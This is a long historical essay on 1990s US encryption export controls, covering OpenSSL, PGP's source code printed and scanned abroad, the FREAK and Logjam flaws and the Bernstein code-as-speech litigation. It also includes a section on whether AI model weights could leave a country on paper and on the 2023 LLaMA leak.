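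SSLeay became a standard part of secure websites that ran on the free web server Apache. According to OpenSSL (2018), *Celebrating 20 years of OpenSSL*, Eric Young and Tim Hudson went to work for C2Net, whose Stronghold web server offered strong encryption to customers anywhere in the world when exported American servers could not. When they left for the American company RSA in 1998, SSLeay's future was uncertain, and a group made up mostly of Apache developers took over the code. They released it as OpenSSL on 23 December 1998. RSA set Young and Hudson up in Brisbane, and in January 1999 it announced a commercial product based on SSLeay. RSA advertised that the product's Australian origin would let American companies sell strong encryption worldwide, in an announcement that John Young (1999) reposted as *RSA Gets SSLeay, Eric, Tim*.

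Neither project needed a leak from the United States. DES was a published standard, Netscape had made its protocol public, and Young could test his work by connecting it to the American software. A capable person with a computer could do the rest in months in their spare time. The controls therefore did very little to delay people like Young or anyone willing to install his software.

### What the controls held back

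Most people used the browser they already had, which abroad was usually an export version of Netscape Navigator or Microsoft's Internet Explorer with 40-bit keys.

The success of some foreign companies is evidence that the controls kept ordinary browsers abroad weak. Baltimore Technologies, an Irish and British company, sold a product that routed a customer's web traffic through a separate program with 128-bit keys. Brokat, in Germany, sold a similar product to banks. Advisers to the President's Export Council, in a 1998 report that Hoffman and colleagues reprint, described how Brokat had grown in four years from almost nothing to 250 employees and half the European market for internet banking, because German banks could not get adequate encryption in American browsers. A bank could escape the controls by paying Brokat, but Brokat would have had nothing to sell if ordinary browsers abroad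 had not stayed weak.

The controls also weakened the encryption in products sold to Americans. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (2005), by Susan Landau and Whitfield Diffie, who co-invented public-key cryptography, attributes this to how companies designed and sold their products. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, so it needed a product it could export. Encryption works best when it is built in from the start, so adding it to a finished product for one market was awkward. Making two versions also cost more, the versions had to work with each other, and selling a stronger one to Americans would have made it obvious to foreign customers that theirs was inferior. Many companies therefore made a single product with weak encryption or none. Diffie and Landau think the government came to value this domestic effect at least as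 much as the effect abroad, since it had no realistic chance of getting a law passed against domestic encryption.

A study by the Commerce Department and the NSA also found in 1996 that American software still dominated world markets, and that the controls may have discouraged its makers from improving the security of general-purpose products.

Diffie and Landau give a technical reason for an intelligence agency to care about ordinary users, even if the people it most wanted to hear could get PGP or a German file-encryption program. Interception equipment has a fraction of a second to select which messages to record. While few messages are encrypted, encryption marks a message as interesting. Once a large share of traffic is encrypted, even with 40-bit keys, the equipment can no longer sort it and the recordings fill the disks. On this account, a government could gain a good deal by keeping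 encryption unusual, even though it could not stop the people most determined to use it.

It is harder to say how much the controls slowed adoption. In August 2000 Diffie and Landau described the encrypted fraction of the world's communications as minuscule, but they blamed difficult engineering and economics as well as politics. Companies had to spend heavily before they saw any benefit, and most of the benefit came only when nearly everyone used encryption. They also conceded that vendors would have made two versions of their products if American customers had demanded security strongly enough. Most web traffic stayed unencrypted until well into the 2010s, long after anyone could export strong encryption. That suggests the controls slowed adoption less than both their critics and their defenders supposed, at least for everyday browsing.

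### Broken keys, lost sales and the flaws of 2015

The delay also did harm, some of it to the people the weak keys were supposed to serve. When Damien Doligez and the MIT student broke 40-bit keys in 1995 and early 1996, they showed that a customer who sent an order form through an exported browser was safe only if nobody bothered to attack the encryption.

DES lasted a little longer. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, unveiled a machine built for less than $250,000 to search DES's 56-bit keys, and it found one in 56 hours. Hoffman and colleagues found that JCP, a British vendor, was soon using the 56-hour figure in its advertising against American products. The US government generally allowed the export of 56-bit products at the end of that December, five months after the machine was unveiled.

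American companies lost sales, though nobody knows how many. Walker said he had only anecdotes, because companies did not like to discuss the subject. He cited a computer manufacturer that had lost two sales in Western Europe, worth about $80 million together, because the systems contained encryption it could not export. His own company wanted to sell encrypted e-mail software to the British Ministry of Defence. It made a 40-bit version and got permission to export it, but found no buyer at home or abroad. It then hired British scientists to rewrite the program from the published specifications, and expected to be able to import the British version into the United States.

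A more lasting harm was discovered in 2015. Browsers and websites select an encryption method when they connect, and the options still included the export-grade methods that developers had added in the 1990s. Hardly anyone used these methods, but many servers would still accept a request to use them.

That March, researchers disclosed a flaw called FREAK. An attacker between the browser and the server could change the browser's opening message into a request for export-grade encryption. The server replied with a 512-bit RSA key, and a browser with the flaw accepted it although it had asked for something better. The attacker could then break the key by factoring a large number, which took a few hours of rented computing, and read the traffic. (Factoring is much quicker than trying every key, so 512 bits is weak for RSA.) Scans by a University of Michigan team found that about 37 per cent of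 servers with certificates that browsers trusted would use these keys. Among the million most popular websites, the share was just under 10 per cent. OpenSSL also had the browser-side flaw. Its ancestor had given foreigners an alternative to export-grade encryption, but it included the weak methods because it had to work with exported American browsers.

Logjam, which researchers disclosed in May, used the same trick on Diffie-Hellman, another way of agreeing keys. The fault was in the protocol, so even browsers with no programming errors were exposed. About 8 per cent of the million most popular sites were vulnerable. Most of the vulnerable servers shared one 512-bit prime number, and after a week of computing on that number, the researchers could break an individual connection in about a minute.

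These percentages measure exposure, and how often anyone exploited it is unknown. Software makers also share the blame, since they could have removed the old methods at any time after 2000. But the export rules had put those methods there, and fifteen years after the rules changed, the methods were still endangering both Americans and foreigners.

### The attempt to bind other countries

When a country restricts its own exporters while its allies sell freely, the main effect is to shift sales to the allies. American officials repeatedly told Walker that countries such as Britain and Germany had the same restrictions, but his purchases suggested otherwise. A distributor in Connecticut shipped the German program overnight without asking anybody's permission. Walker guessed that the allies were following the looser rules of CoCom, the Cold War committee that coordinated Western export controls,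 and so could ship almost anywhere outside the Soviet bloc and a few other states.

The Wassenaar Arrangement, a looser body that includes Russia, replaced CoCom after it closed in 1994. The United States pressed for common rules on encryption for two years, and the 33 members agreed on a set in December 1998. They dropped controls on products with keys of up to 56 bits. In return, they began controlling mass-market software with keys longer than 64 bits, which most members had not controlled before. The Global Internet Liberty Campaign, a coalition of civil-liberties groups, feared that this would reverse some of the recent relaxation. Its survey of national laws, *Cryptography and Liberty 1999* (1999), called export controls the most powerful remaining obstacle to the spread of encryption.

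The agreement had large gaps. It was not a treaty, and each government decided for itself which licences to grant. It exempted public domain software, which included free programs such as OpenSSL, released that same month. Several countries with encryption industries did not belong, including Israel, Mexico and Estonia. Check Point, which Hoffman and colleagues describe as the leading seller of firewalls, was based in Israel. The Estonian company Cybernetica told customers that Estonian law let it export strong encryption almost anywhere.

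Nobody can say whether the members would have closed those gaps, because the United States relaxed its own controls first. In January 2000 it freed most encryption exports, whatever the key length, and at the end of that year the members removed the 64-bit limit.

### Why Washington gave way

As Hoffman and colleagues summarize it, the National Research Council's 1996 report advised the government to promote commercial encryption, allow exports of DES, and progressively relax the controls without abolishing them. The committee, led by former Deputy Secretary of State Kenneth Dam, included people from law, intelligence and computer science. It thought widespread use of encryption was "inevitable in the long run" and on balance a good thing.

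Policy up to the end of 1998 looks roughly like the committee's plan, carried out late. The release of 56-bit keys after the DES machine also fits a reading in which the government stopped controlling each key length once that length had lost its value for interception. But this reading doesn't explain January 2000, when the government released keys too long for any machine to search. By then it had stopped trying to keep strong encryption from ordinary foreign customers.

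Diffie and Landau put most weight on economics. In 1950 a ban on exports cost American companies little because they had few foreign customers for the goods it covered. By the 1990s most of their potential customers were abroad, foreign manufacturers could supply those customers, and the growth of the web had made encryption commercially important. The same controls therefore cost American companies more each year while achieving less. Diffie and Landau write that industry saw the outcome in 2000 as its victory in a long tug of war.

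Others give more credit to the campaigners. New America's *Lessons From the Crypto Wars* describes a sustained, coordinated effort by industry groups, privacy advocates and technologists. Giacomello, in an article on the "cryptowars", calls the alliance between companies and civil-liberties groups accidental, and thinks that by 2000 democratic policymakers had accepted its economic and social arguments. The campaign had also reached Congress by then. Committees in both chambers reported encryption bills in 1999, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, though neither bill became law. Courts were hearing challenges to the rules at the same time.

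*Survey of World Wide Availability of Cryptographic Products*, George Washington University's page for the 1999 report on foreign encryption products, says that the report arguably led to changes in the controls. The timing is suggestive, since Congress heard the findings in June and the White House announced the new policy in September. But officials had known about hundreds of foreign products since 1993, and in 1996 the President had declared them irrelevant to licensing, so the number of products alone was probably not enough to change the policy.

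The roles of foreign competition and lobbying in ending the controls are hard to separate. American vendors lost sales only because foreign customers had something else to buy, and they lobbied because they were losing sales or expected to. The 1996 government study found American software still dominant, so for most of the industry the danger probably lay in the future. A handful of companies like Brokat may have done more to change minds than the several hundred other products in the surveys, because they showed what American companies stood to lose. The pressures also rose together, so we can't know what would have happened in 1999 without any one of them. Within about eighteen months, the government faced a cheap machine that broke DES, many new internet businesses, two bills in Congress and the court cases.

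The largest gap in the evidence is what intelligence agencies read between 1990 and 2000 that stronger encryption would have hidden from them. Only the agencies know, and without that information nobody can say whether the delay was justified. Later policy offers weak evidence. Diffie and Landau's *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy* argues that the US government did not bring the controls back after the attacks of September 2001, though it had every political opportunity to do so. That could mean officials had concluded that the controls never did much good. It could equally mean that the controls had worked for a while but no longer could, because strong encryption was already in web browsers.

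## How the PGP source code left the country as a printed book

PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a program that encrypted e-mail with public-key cryptography, had foreign users for years before anyone carried its source code abroad in a book. Philip Zimmermann, a software engineer in Colorado, released it free of charge in June 1991. He hurried because a Senate bill contained a non-binding resolution that makers of communications equipment should give the government a way to read what their customers sent. Zimmermann explains in *Declaration of Philip R. Zimmermann*, a statement for Bernstein's lawsuit, that he wanted Americans to have good cryptography before it became illegal, and gave the program away so that it would spread widely. The resolution failed soon afterwards.

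### The Customs investigation

People shared PGP over the internet and dial-up bulletin boards, and it soon left the United States. Programmers abroad began to improve it. Zimmermann (1995), in *Author's preface to the book*, says that very little of his original code was left by the end of 1994, mostly routines for arithmetic on very large numbers. He thanks Peter Gutmann in New Zealand and Branko Lankester in the Netherlands, among others.

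The US Customs Service suspected Zimmermann of violating the ITAR and investigated him for three years. In November 1994, its officers held him at Dulles airport, near Washington, as he came home from a speaking tour. They questioned him without a lawyer, although he repeatedly asked for one. The government closed the case in January 1996 without charging him, so it produced no ruling on whether releasing a program inside the United States counts as exporting it if foreigners copy it.

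The investigation frightened people. Zimmermann left Hal Finney, who had worked on version 2.0, out of his preface because Finney lived in the United States and prosecutors could easily reach him. But the investigation did not bring back any copies from abroad, and Zimmermann thought the publicity had made PGP more popular. In the month the case closed, Ståle Schumacher in Norway was preparing an international version. Schumacher (1996) says in *Pretty Good Privacy version 2.6.3i* that he started from the source code of MIT's official release, and that people could use the result in almost any country except the United States.

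### The MIT Press book

By then the source code was also on sale in bookshops. On 24 January 1995 MIT Press asked the State Department to confirm that the arms rules did not cover a forthcoming book, *PGP: Source Code and Internals*. MIT Press told officials that the book contained all the code for a full working copy of PGP 2.6.2, in a typeface a computer scanner could read, and that anyone who scanned and compiled the code would have a working encryption program.

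When no answer came, MIT Press wrote again to say that it would publish unless it heard back within ten days, then published the book at $55 a copy. Zimmermann dates publication to March 1995, though an MIT Press notice still listed the book as due in late May. He heard informally that the State Department, the Commerce Department and the NSA could not agree on an answer. They had still not replied when he made his statement for Bernstein, after the criminal case had closed.

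The book went abroad without official approval. In September 1995 Michael Hortmann, a mathematician at the University of Bremen, reported that international distributors were selling it despite a warning in its foreword that it might not be exportable. Hortmann (1995) says in *new source of PGP sourcecode* that his students had already scanned the whole book, producing about 150 megabytes of images, and were converting the images to text. He planned to keep the images and every intermediate file as proof that the code came from the book and not from an illegal download. He was also trying to find out whether German law let him publish the result.

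### Why paper could leave and a disk could not

The ITAR exempted information in the "public domain", which included anything on open sale in bookshops. The State Department had accepted that the exemption covered Bruce Schneier's *Applied Cryptography*, another book containing encryption source code. But when the engineer Phil Karn asked to export essentially the same code on a floppy disk, the department ruled that the disk was a defence article and could not be in the public domain. Karn challenged the ruling in court.

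Karn turned part of the book back into a file to show how little separated the two. In his account, quoted in Finney (1997), he photocopied the 18 pages that contained Triple DES, a stronger form of DES, in about five minutes, then scanned them in about an hour and a half with an ordinary office scanner and off-the-shelf software. He spent about an hour of that learning to use the equipment. Finney commented that this was easier than writing the program but "still far from a turnkey operation". That was fair for 18 pages, and the work would matter much more for several thousand.

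If the difference amounted to an afternoon's work, it is hard to see what security purpose it served. The distinction is better explained by politics and constitutional law. Zimmermann expected officials to have trouble banning the export of a book that anyone could find in a library. EFF made a similar argument in *Scanning the Source Code*, a chapter of the book in which it published the design of its DES-breaking machine. It argued that officials had backed away from censoring printed work because they expected to lose in court, since "Judges understand books" and might be less sure about floppy disks and the internet. EFF was not neutral, since it was suing the government at the time, but its explanation fits the agencies' long silence over the MIT Press request.

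The Commerce Department's rules of December 1996 put the exception for print in writing, though the Bureau of Export Administration kept open the option of controlling scannable source code or object code on paper. Treating print differently from electronic code made some sense by the Bureau's own reasoning, since paper cannot encrypt anything. But scannable code on paper is only one step from a program that can. The Bureau would also have struggled to define "scannable", since almost any clear print can be scanned with enough patience. It never had to, because the rules of January 2000 let people post publicly available source code online.

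### Printing PGP 5.0 for scanners

In 1997 Zimmermann's new company, Pretty Good Privacy, Inc., printed the source code of PGP 5.0, which filled more than 6,000 pages in 12 volumes. It did so in mid-June, before it released the program, according to The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned*. The books were on public sale. Goldberg received a set from a company representative at a cypherpunks meeting at Stanford, and wrote in *PGP 5.0 source available (but not online yet)* (1997) that a bookshop in Mountain View, California, would sell the five volumes of platform-independent code for $94.

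Scanning the book was difficult because a program must be exactly right. Optical character recognition, the software that turns a picture of a page into text, makes mistakes, and it often changes unfamiliar strings into something more like ordinary language. In *text formatting in literary works*, a volunteer who signed himself Antonomasia (1997) reports that the software read "cfb", the abbreviation for a way of using a cipher, as "cib", and "*bn" as "*ten".

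The company therefore printed a checksum on every line, a short code calculated from the characters in that line. After scanning a page, a volunteer ran a program that recalculated the codes from the scanned text. If a code did not match, the line contained a mistake, which the volunteer fixed by checking the printed page. Each page also carried an error-correcting code.

In practice the system was harder to use than it sounds:

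- The checksums counted spaces, which nobody could see. A tab had its own printed symbol, but it hid any spaces next to it, so a line could look perfect and still fail. Volunteers had to guess how many spaces it contained.
- The software sometimes misread the checksums themselves. Antonomasia's team found one with two wrong digits that still looked like a valid code.
- Programmers' comments, which a compiler ignores, took up perhaps 30 per cent of the proofreading.
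- Some volunteers had to work without the printed page because somebody had mislaid it.

In June, Lucky Green, a member of the cypherpunks list, asked for proofreaders outside the United States. Each would correct 100 pages and needed a computer that could run the checking programs, but didn't need a scanner. Asking only foreigners was prudent because the 1996 rules also restricted Americans from giving technical help to people developing encryption abroad. Some on the list thought the effort unnecessary. Adam Back, a British cryptographer, suggested filling a book with two-dimensional barcodes, which would need less paper. Another subscriber wondered why nobody sent the scanned text back to the United States, where someone could compare it with the original and export a list of corrections containing no encryption code.

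The volunteers finished the job by hand in August at Hacking in Progress, an open-air computer festival in the Netherlands. Financial Cryptography's *Historical copy of PGP 5.0i for sale* (2008) describes about 20 people at the busiest time, working in twos and threes across the campsite and bringing finished files back to the cypherpunks' tent. They uploaded the last of the code around 3 a.m. *Encryption detour discovered from PC week* (Farber, 1997) relays a magazine report that a perfect copy was on the University of Oslo's website on Monday 11 August. The Financial Cryptography post quotes a figure of more than 70 people and over 1,000 hours for the whole project, while Antonomasia counted about 80 proofreaders. At 1,000 hours, each page took about ten minutes.

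Schumacher said on his web page, quoted in The Irish Times, that Zimmermann and his company had no part in the project. The company did not take part in the scanning, but it had designed the pages to be scanned. Its licence for the code, Pretty Good Privacy, Inc.'s *PGP International Freeware, Version 5.0 (Source Code Version)* (1997), gives peer review as the reason for publication, so that independent cryptographers could check the program for hidden back doors. The licence cites the export exemption for print and covers only source code that came from a printed book. Foreign programmers who sent in improvements had to state that nobody at the company had given them technical help. Peer review was a real benefit, but the company's lawyers plainly also had the risk of prosecution in mind.

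Scanning and proofreading the next version went much faster. *Surprisingly fast PGP5.5(i) scanning and proofreading* (Camphausen, 1998) contains an account by Teun Nijssen of Tilburg University, who did the work with Schumacher between Christmas and 5 January. They needed about 100 hours and no other volunteers. A scanner with an automatic feeder took a little under 30 seconds a page and got through about 10,000 pages, including some 3,000 that they discarded because the first results were poor. They then corrected 5,000 pages. The company had printed tabs and repeated spaces as small triangles and supplied a much better repair program. With these changes, even a difficult batch of 100 pages took no more than four hours to correct.

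EFF used the same tools for its own book in 1998 and added a way for readers to start without already having them. A reader scanned one page containing a short program, corrected it by hand, and ran it on its own scanned text to find remaining mistakes. The corrected program then checked a longer one, which checked the rest of the book.

Muffett, in *The PGPi scanning project*, gives the PGP 5.0 books too much credit for worldwide access to strong cryptography. An electronic copy of PGP 5.0 had already appeared on a Dutch server by July, presumably through an illegal export, and foreigners had been using earlier versions for six years. They could also get other strong programs, such as Eric Young's. The scanning gave people abroad a copy whose legal origin they could prove, and Nijssen cared enough about that to say he would have refused any special help from the company. It also made the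 government's distinction between paper and disks look foolish, which was useful to the people challenging that distinction in court.

### A trillion parameters on paper

Could someone also take model weights out of a country as a printed book? Short programs are easy to print. Back used to end his e-mails with a few lines of code that performed RSA encryption, short enough to fit on a T-shirt. In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, Muffett predicted that people would be printing weights on T-shirts by 2026.

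The arithmetic is against it. Take a model with a trillion parameters and store each in one byte, which makes 10¹² bytes. A standard way to print such data uses 64 different characters and fits three bytes into four of them. A page with 72 lines of 70 characters has 5,040 characters and so holds 3,780 bytes. The number of pages is then

10¹² ÷ 3,780 ≈ 265 million.

For the same model, a network connection that carries a billion bits a second needs

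8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10⁹ bits per second = 8,000 seconds,

or a little over two hours.

| | PGP 5.0 source code | Trillion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Printed pages | over 6,000 | about 265 million |
| Volumes of 500 pages | 12 | about 530,000 |
| Height of the stack, printed on both sides | about 30 centimetres | about 13 kilometres |
| Scanning time at 30 seconds a page | about 50 hours | about 250 years |

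A thousand scanners could finish in about three months, so a determined government could do it, but it would have no reason to, because anyone able to print the weights already has the file and could send it in an afternoon. Even if Back's barcodes held a hundred times as much as a page of characters, the model would fill more than two and a half million pages. A small model with eight billion parameters, compressed to half a byte each, would still need about a million pages of ordinary characters.

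Scanning errors would be harder to correct in printed model weights than in most of PGP. A proofreader who sees "cib" in a program can often work out that it should be "cfb", but has no such clue to a wrong digit in a list of weights. PGP's books contained a small amount of data like this, in a compressed file called BINARIES.ZIP, which Nijssen remembered as the "true horror" of version 5.0. For version 5.5, instead of correcting this data by eye, he rescanned every page that had an error, which cut the number of pages left to fix from 217 to 30 and then to six. All the weights would need the same treatment, although a model can tolerate a few slightly wrong numbers better than a compressed file can.

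Printing model weights would also demonstrate nothing, because nobody could read them. Zimmermann's books looked like other programming books, and people could learn from them, though he admitted that his code was not a good example of style. A judge shown half a million volumes of random-looking characters would have less reason to see an ordinary book. The volunteers of 1997 needed paper because the law treated it differently. A model's developer would need it only if the rules controlled weights as files but exempted them in print. If the exclusion for published material covers weights posted online, the developer doesn't need to print them.

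### Copies that nobody can recall

The book is therefore a poor model for how weights would escape control, and PGP's earlier spread is a better one. By the time Customs began to investigate Zimmermann, people in many countries had copies of his program and could make more at no cost. Charging him might have discouraged the next programmer, but it could not have removed the copies already abroad. The same is true of any file that enough people have downloaded, whether it contains source code, object code or weights, and regardless of the legal status of books.

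Meta's LLaMA models were an early case of model weights leaking. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights to researchers who applied for access and accepted a licence that ruled out commercial use. About a week later somebody posted a link to them on the message board 4chan. The link used BitTorrent, with which people downloading a file also pass pieces of it to one another, so there was no central server to shut down. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but could do nothing about those on private computers. The largest model had 65 billion parameters, which at two bytes each is 130 gigabytes. That would fill about 34 million printed pages and takes around 17 minutes to download on a one-gigabit line.

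Within weeks, hobbyists were running the smaller LLaMA models on laptops. In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 for anyone to download, under a licence that allowed most commercial use, and publishing weights has since become common. A leak now matters mainly for closed-weight models such as Anthropic's Fable, whose developer can switch off access only while nobody else has the weights. Developers of open-weight models such as gpt-oss-120b and GLM-5.2 have already published theirs.

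Some control over a technology remains even after a copy gets out that nobody can recall. The people who scanned PGP 5.0 had to start again with new books for version 5.5. Similarly, a leaked model stays the same unless somebody pays to train it further, and its developer can still keep the next one private. Companies that obey the law may refuse to use an illegal copy, as Meta's licence terms gave them reason to do in 2023. Hardware also limits who can use a leaked model. PGP ran on an ordinary personal computer of the 1990s, but a trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter needs about a thousand gigabytes of memory to load in full, far more than a laptop has. Far fewer people could run such a model at a useful speed than could store it.

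## What the courts decided about encryption source code

The scanned books let PGP's supporters avoid the licensing rules. Daniel Bernstein asked judges to strike the rules down, and a federal appeals court ruled for him in 1999 but withdrew its opinion a few months later. The government then relaxed the rules, and the case ended without a final ruling on them. Other courts also accepted that source code can be speech, but most of the judges who then considered whether the government could restrict it decided that it could.

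### Snuffle and the State Department

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Bernstein noticed that the ITAR controlled encryption programs but not one-way hash functions, which turn a text into a short string from which nobody can feasibly work out the text. He thought the distinction was absurd because anyone could build an encryption program around a hash function, and he wrote a program called Snuffle to prove it. Snuffle hashes the secret key together with text it has already handled, and uses the result to encrypt the next few characters. Someone with the same key can produce the same result and decrypt them.

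The source code filled fewer than four printed pages, according to the appeals court's opinion in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (Fletcher, 1999). The code left out the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything until a user supplied one.

According to IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*, Bernstein first asked the State Department in June 1992 whether he needed a licence to publish his work. The department replied that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a licence to export any version of it, including the source code, an academic paper containing the mathematics, and instructions that restated the code in English. They corresponded at length without settling what he could publish.

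Bernstein sued in 1995 with EFF's support. That June, the department said that the ITAR did not restrict his paper after all, only the code and the English instructions. Bernstein, a student, had by then had reason to think for about three years that he needed an arms licence to publish a mathematics paper. According to an unofficial transcript kept by EFF, the government's lawyer still maintained at the appeal hearing in December 1997 that the software itself needed a licence.

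### Three rulings in the district court

Judge Marilyn Hall Patel, in San Francisco, ruled for Bernstein three times. In April 1996 she held that the First Amendment protects source code as speech. That December she held that the ITAR's licensing scheme for encryption was unconstitutional. The victory lasted only until the end of the month, when the Commerce Department took over encryption controls and issued its own rules.

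Bernstein added the Commerce Department to his lawsuit, and in August 1997 Patel held that the new rules had the same defects. PastPaperHero's *Bernstein v. United States Department of State*, a guide for law students, reports that she also refused to give electronic publication less protection than print. That undercut the government's distinction between books and disks. She ordered the department to stop enforcing the invalid provisions, but a stay suspended her order while the government appealed.

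### The Ninth Circuit panel's reasoning

The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and lost two to one on 6 May 1999. Judge Betty Fletcher, writing for the majority, concentrated on whether the licensing scheme was a prior restraint, a rule that forbids speech before it happens. American courts presume that such rules are unconstitutional. They are especially suspicious of licences for speech, because applicants may censor themselves to please the licensing official, and outsiders can't easily tell when the official is abusing the power.

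Bernstein challenged the rules "on their face", meaning as written and for everyone, not just as the government had applied them to him. He therefore didn't have to apply for a licence first and could argue on behalf of other cryptographers. To bring such a challenge, he had to show that the rules gave officials too much discretion and were closely tied to expression.

Officials clearly had broad discretion. They decided case by case whether an export was consistent with national security and foreign policy, and that standard could justify almost any decision.

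Fletcher spent longer on whether source code is expressive. She described it as text that people write for others to read, even if only trained programmers can follow it easily. Cryptographers use it much as mathematicians use equations. An English description of a cipher can leave out details that its security depends on, while source code sets out every step. Other researchers can also compile the code and try to break the cipher.

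To show what kind of idea a program can express, Fletcher quoted the computer scientist Harold Abelson. The square root of X is the number that gives X when multiplied by itself. This definition doesn't explain how to find the root, but a method attributed to Heron of Alexandria does. It starts with a guess, averages the guess with X divided by the guess, and repeats with the result as the new guess until the answer is close enough. Starting from 1, two rounds give about 1.417 for the square root of 2, which is about 1.414. Abelson wrote the same method as a short program.

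The government argued that source code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can control a computer without telling the user anything. Fletcher replied that a computer cannot run source code until somebody compiles it, which is a weak answer because compiling can take only a few keystrokes. Her better answer was that computers would soon respond to spoken commands, and that this should not allow the government to license what people say. A text therefore keeps some constitutional protection even when it has a useful function. This leaves open how far the government may regulate the function, which became the main issue in later cases.

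Fletcher also rejected a comparison between the encryption rules and general laws such as building codes. A city could misuse building permits to punish a hostile newspaper, but only when the newspaper wanted to build something. The encryption rules, however, regularly required cryptographers to show officials what they wanted to publish.

### The safeguards of Freedman v. Maryland

A licensing scheme for speech can be constitutional if it has strict enough procedural safeguards. The Supreme Court set out three in *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship. Fletcher compared the Commerce Department's rules with these safeguards and agreed with Patel that the rules were "woefully inadequate".

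| What *Freedman* requires | What the encryption rules provided |
|---|---|
| A decision within a short, fixed time | 90 days, but no limit if officials referred the application to the President, and no firm limit on an appeal within the department |
| Prompt review by a judge | No review by a judge |
| The censor must go to court and prove that it may stop the speech | The applicant had to seek permission, and the government could refuse without going to court |

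These defects are procedural, so the government could in principle have corrected them and continued to license source code. The change would have been awkward because *Freedman* would have required officials to justify each refusal before a judge, and the President had said in 1996 that courts could not examine the foreign availability of encryption without exposing classified information.

Fletcher kept the holding narrow. She wrote that much software is surely not expressive, and the panel expressed no opinion on object code because the record contained nothing about its expressive uses. She also left open whether the rules targeted the content of speech, which would have required the strictest constitutional test. The opinion therefore helped researchers who wanted to publish source code much more than companies that wanted to sell finished encryption products abroad.

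Fletcher made two further comments that were not part of the holding. She thought that a government trying to stop the flow of scientific ideas, as distinct from products, was striking at the core of the First Amendment. She also suggested that controls on encryption might affect the privacy rights of everyone who communicates electronically, since encryption could restore some of the privacy they had lost, but she left that question for another case.

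### The dissent

Judge Thomas Nelson thought the majority had misunderstood what people mainly do with encryption code. He compared source code to a tool for building an encryption machine. In his view, a few academics discuss it, but most people who receive it want to keep their messages secret and have no interest in reading it, so exporting it is closer to conduct than to speech. He quoted the district judge in *Junger v. Daley*, a similar case in Ohio, who had found encryption software indistinguishable in function from encryption hardware.

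Nelson also cited the exemption for print. The Commerce Department controlled encryption in both hardware and software but let scholars publish articles containing source code on paper. Nelson thought this showed that the department was targeting what the code could do, not the ideas in it. But the exemption was less secure than Nelson suggested because, as the majority had pointed out, the department had reserved the option to control printed code that could be scanned.

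Despite his criticism of the majority, Nelson thought Bernstein might well have a First Amendment claim over his own academic work, and would have sent the case back for the district court to consider it. He objected to striking down the rules for everyone just because some people use code expressively. Judge Myron Bright, who cast the deciding vote, joined Fletcher's opinion but acknowledged that Nelson had a point about code's function, and suggested that the Supreme Court might review the case.

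Nelson was probably right about what most users wanted. Fletcher had the better answer on official discretion, because Bernstein's years of letters showed how little a scientist could learn in advance about what the rules allowed.

### The withdrawn opinion

The government asked for a rehearing before a larger group of the court's judges, and EFF (1999) reported that the court agreed to one on 30 September. In an order, *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (Hug, 1999), the chief judge announced that a majority of the eligible active judges had voted to rehear the case and that the court was withdrawing the panel's opinion.

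The court dropped the rehearing as moot after the January 2000 relaxation let people post publicly available source code online, meaning there was no longer a live dispute to resolve. Bernstein went back to the district court to challenge the remaining rules, but it dismissed his case in 2003 because the government was not threatening to enforce them against him.

People still cite the panel's opinion as settled law. In The Garrison Center's *If the US Government Won’t Respect Freedom of Speech* (2026), Thomas Knapp argues that the government cannot control AI models because they are code and the Ninth Circuit affirmed that code is speech. Josh Blackman's *The Right to Code and Share Arms* (2020) is far more careful, but it also cites the panel's opinion to support protection for code without mentioning that the opinion was withdrawn.

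A withdrawn opinion binds no court, even within the Ninth Circuit. Patel's rulings did not bind other judges either, because a district court's decision is not binding precedent. Judges can still adopt Fletcher's reasoning if they find it persuasive. Knapp's argument would have a problem even if the opinion had survived, because Fletcher expressly declined to hold that all software is expressive. American law also allows many restrictions on speech, so the government may still be able to restrict software that counts as speech.

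### Karn, Junger and Corley

In March 1996, a month before Patel's first ruling, a Washington district court ruled against Phil Karn, who had asked to export the code from *Applied Cryptography* on a floppy disk. Judge Charles Richey assumed that the First Amendment covered the source code on the disk. He applied intermediate scrutiny, the usual test for rules that aim at something other than the content of speech. Such a rule must serve an important interest and must not burden speech substantially more than necessary. Richey found that the government was trying to keep encryption from foreign intelligence targets, regardless of the ideas the code expressed, and upheld the control. The appeals court later sent the case back because the Commerce Department had taken over the rules, without deciding whether Richey was right.

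Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his website to show how computers work. The government let him export his textbook in print without a licence but required one for the programs. He challenged that requirement and lost in the district court in 1998, in the ruling that Nelson quoted. The Sixth Circuit, the appeals court for Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, reversed that ruling in April 2000. The appeals court compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate.

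Eric Corley, who published a hackers' magazine, posted a program called DeCSS that decrypted DVDs. Film companies sued him under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which bans distributing tools that bypass copy protection. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, accepted that code can be speech but upheld the ban.

| Case | Court | Object | Holding | Test applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
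| *Karn v. Department of State* (1996) | District court, Washington, DC | Encryption source code on a floppy disk | Assumed that the code was speech and upheld the export control | Intermediate scrutiny |
| *Junger v. Daley* (2000) | Sixth Circuit | Encryption source code for a website | The First Amendment protects source code; no ruling on the export rules | Intermediate scrutiny, left to the lower court to apply |
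| *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) | Second Circuit | Source code and object code for unlocking DVDs | Code can be speech, but Congress may ban distribution for what the code does | Intermediate scrutiny |

The table simplifies the Second Circuit's decision. According to a later appeals opinion, *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (Krause, 2026), the Second Circuit held that a programmer's instructions to a computer are never protected speech, while what a program communicates to an ordinary user may or may not be. It treated code that one programmer sends to another as presumptively speech, and this can include object code, since some programmers can get information from it. The Second Circuit upheld the ban on DeCSS because Congress had targeted the program's ability to unlock discs, which was not speech.

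The Ninth Circuit panel's opinion rejecting the licensing scheme is consistent with upholding the ban in *Corley*. Congress had banned a kind of program, and judges decided whether Corley had broken the law. Bernstein, however, had to ask officials for permission under a vague standard, with no firm deadline and no judicial review of a refusal.

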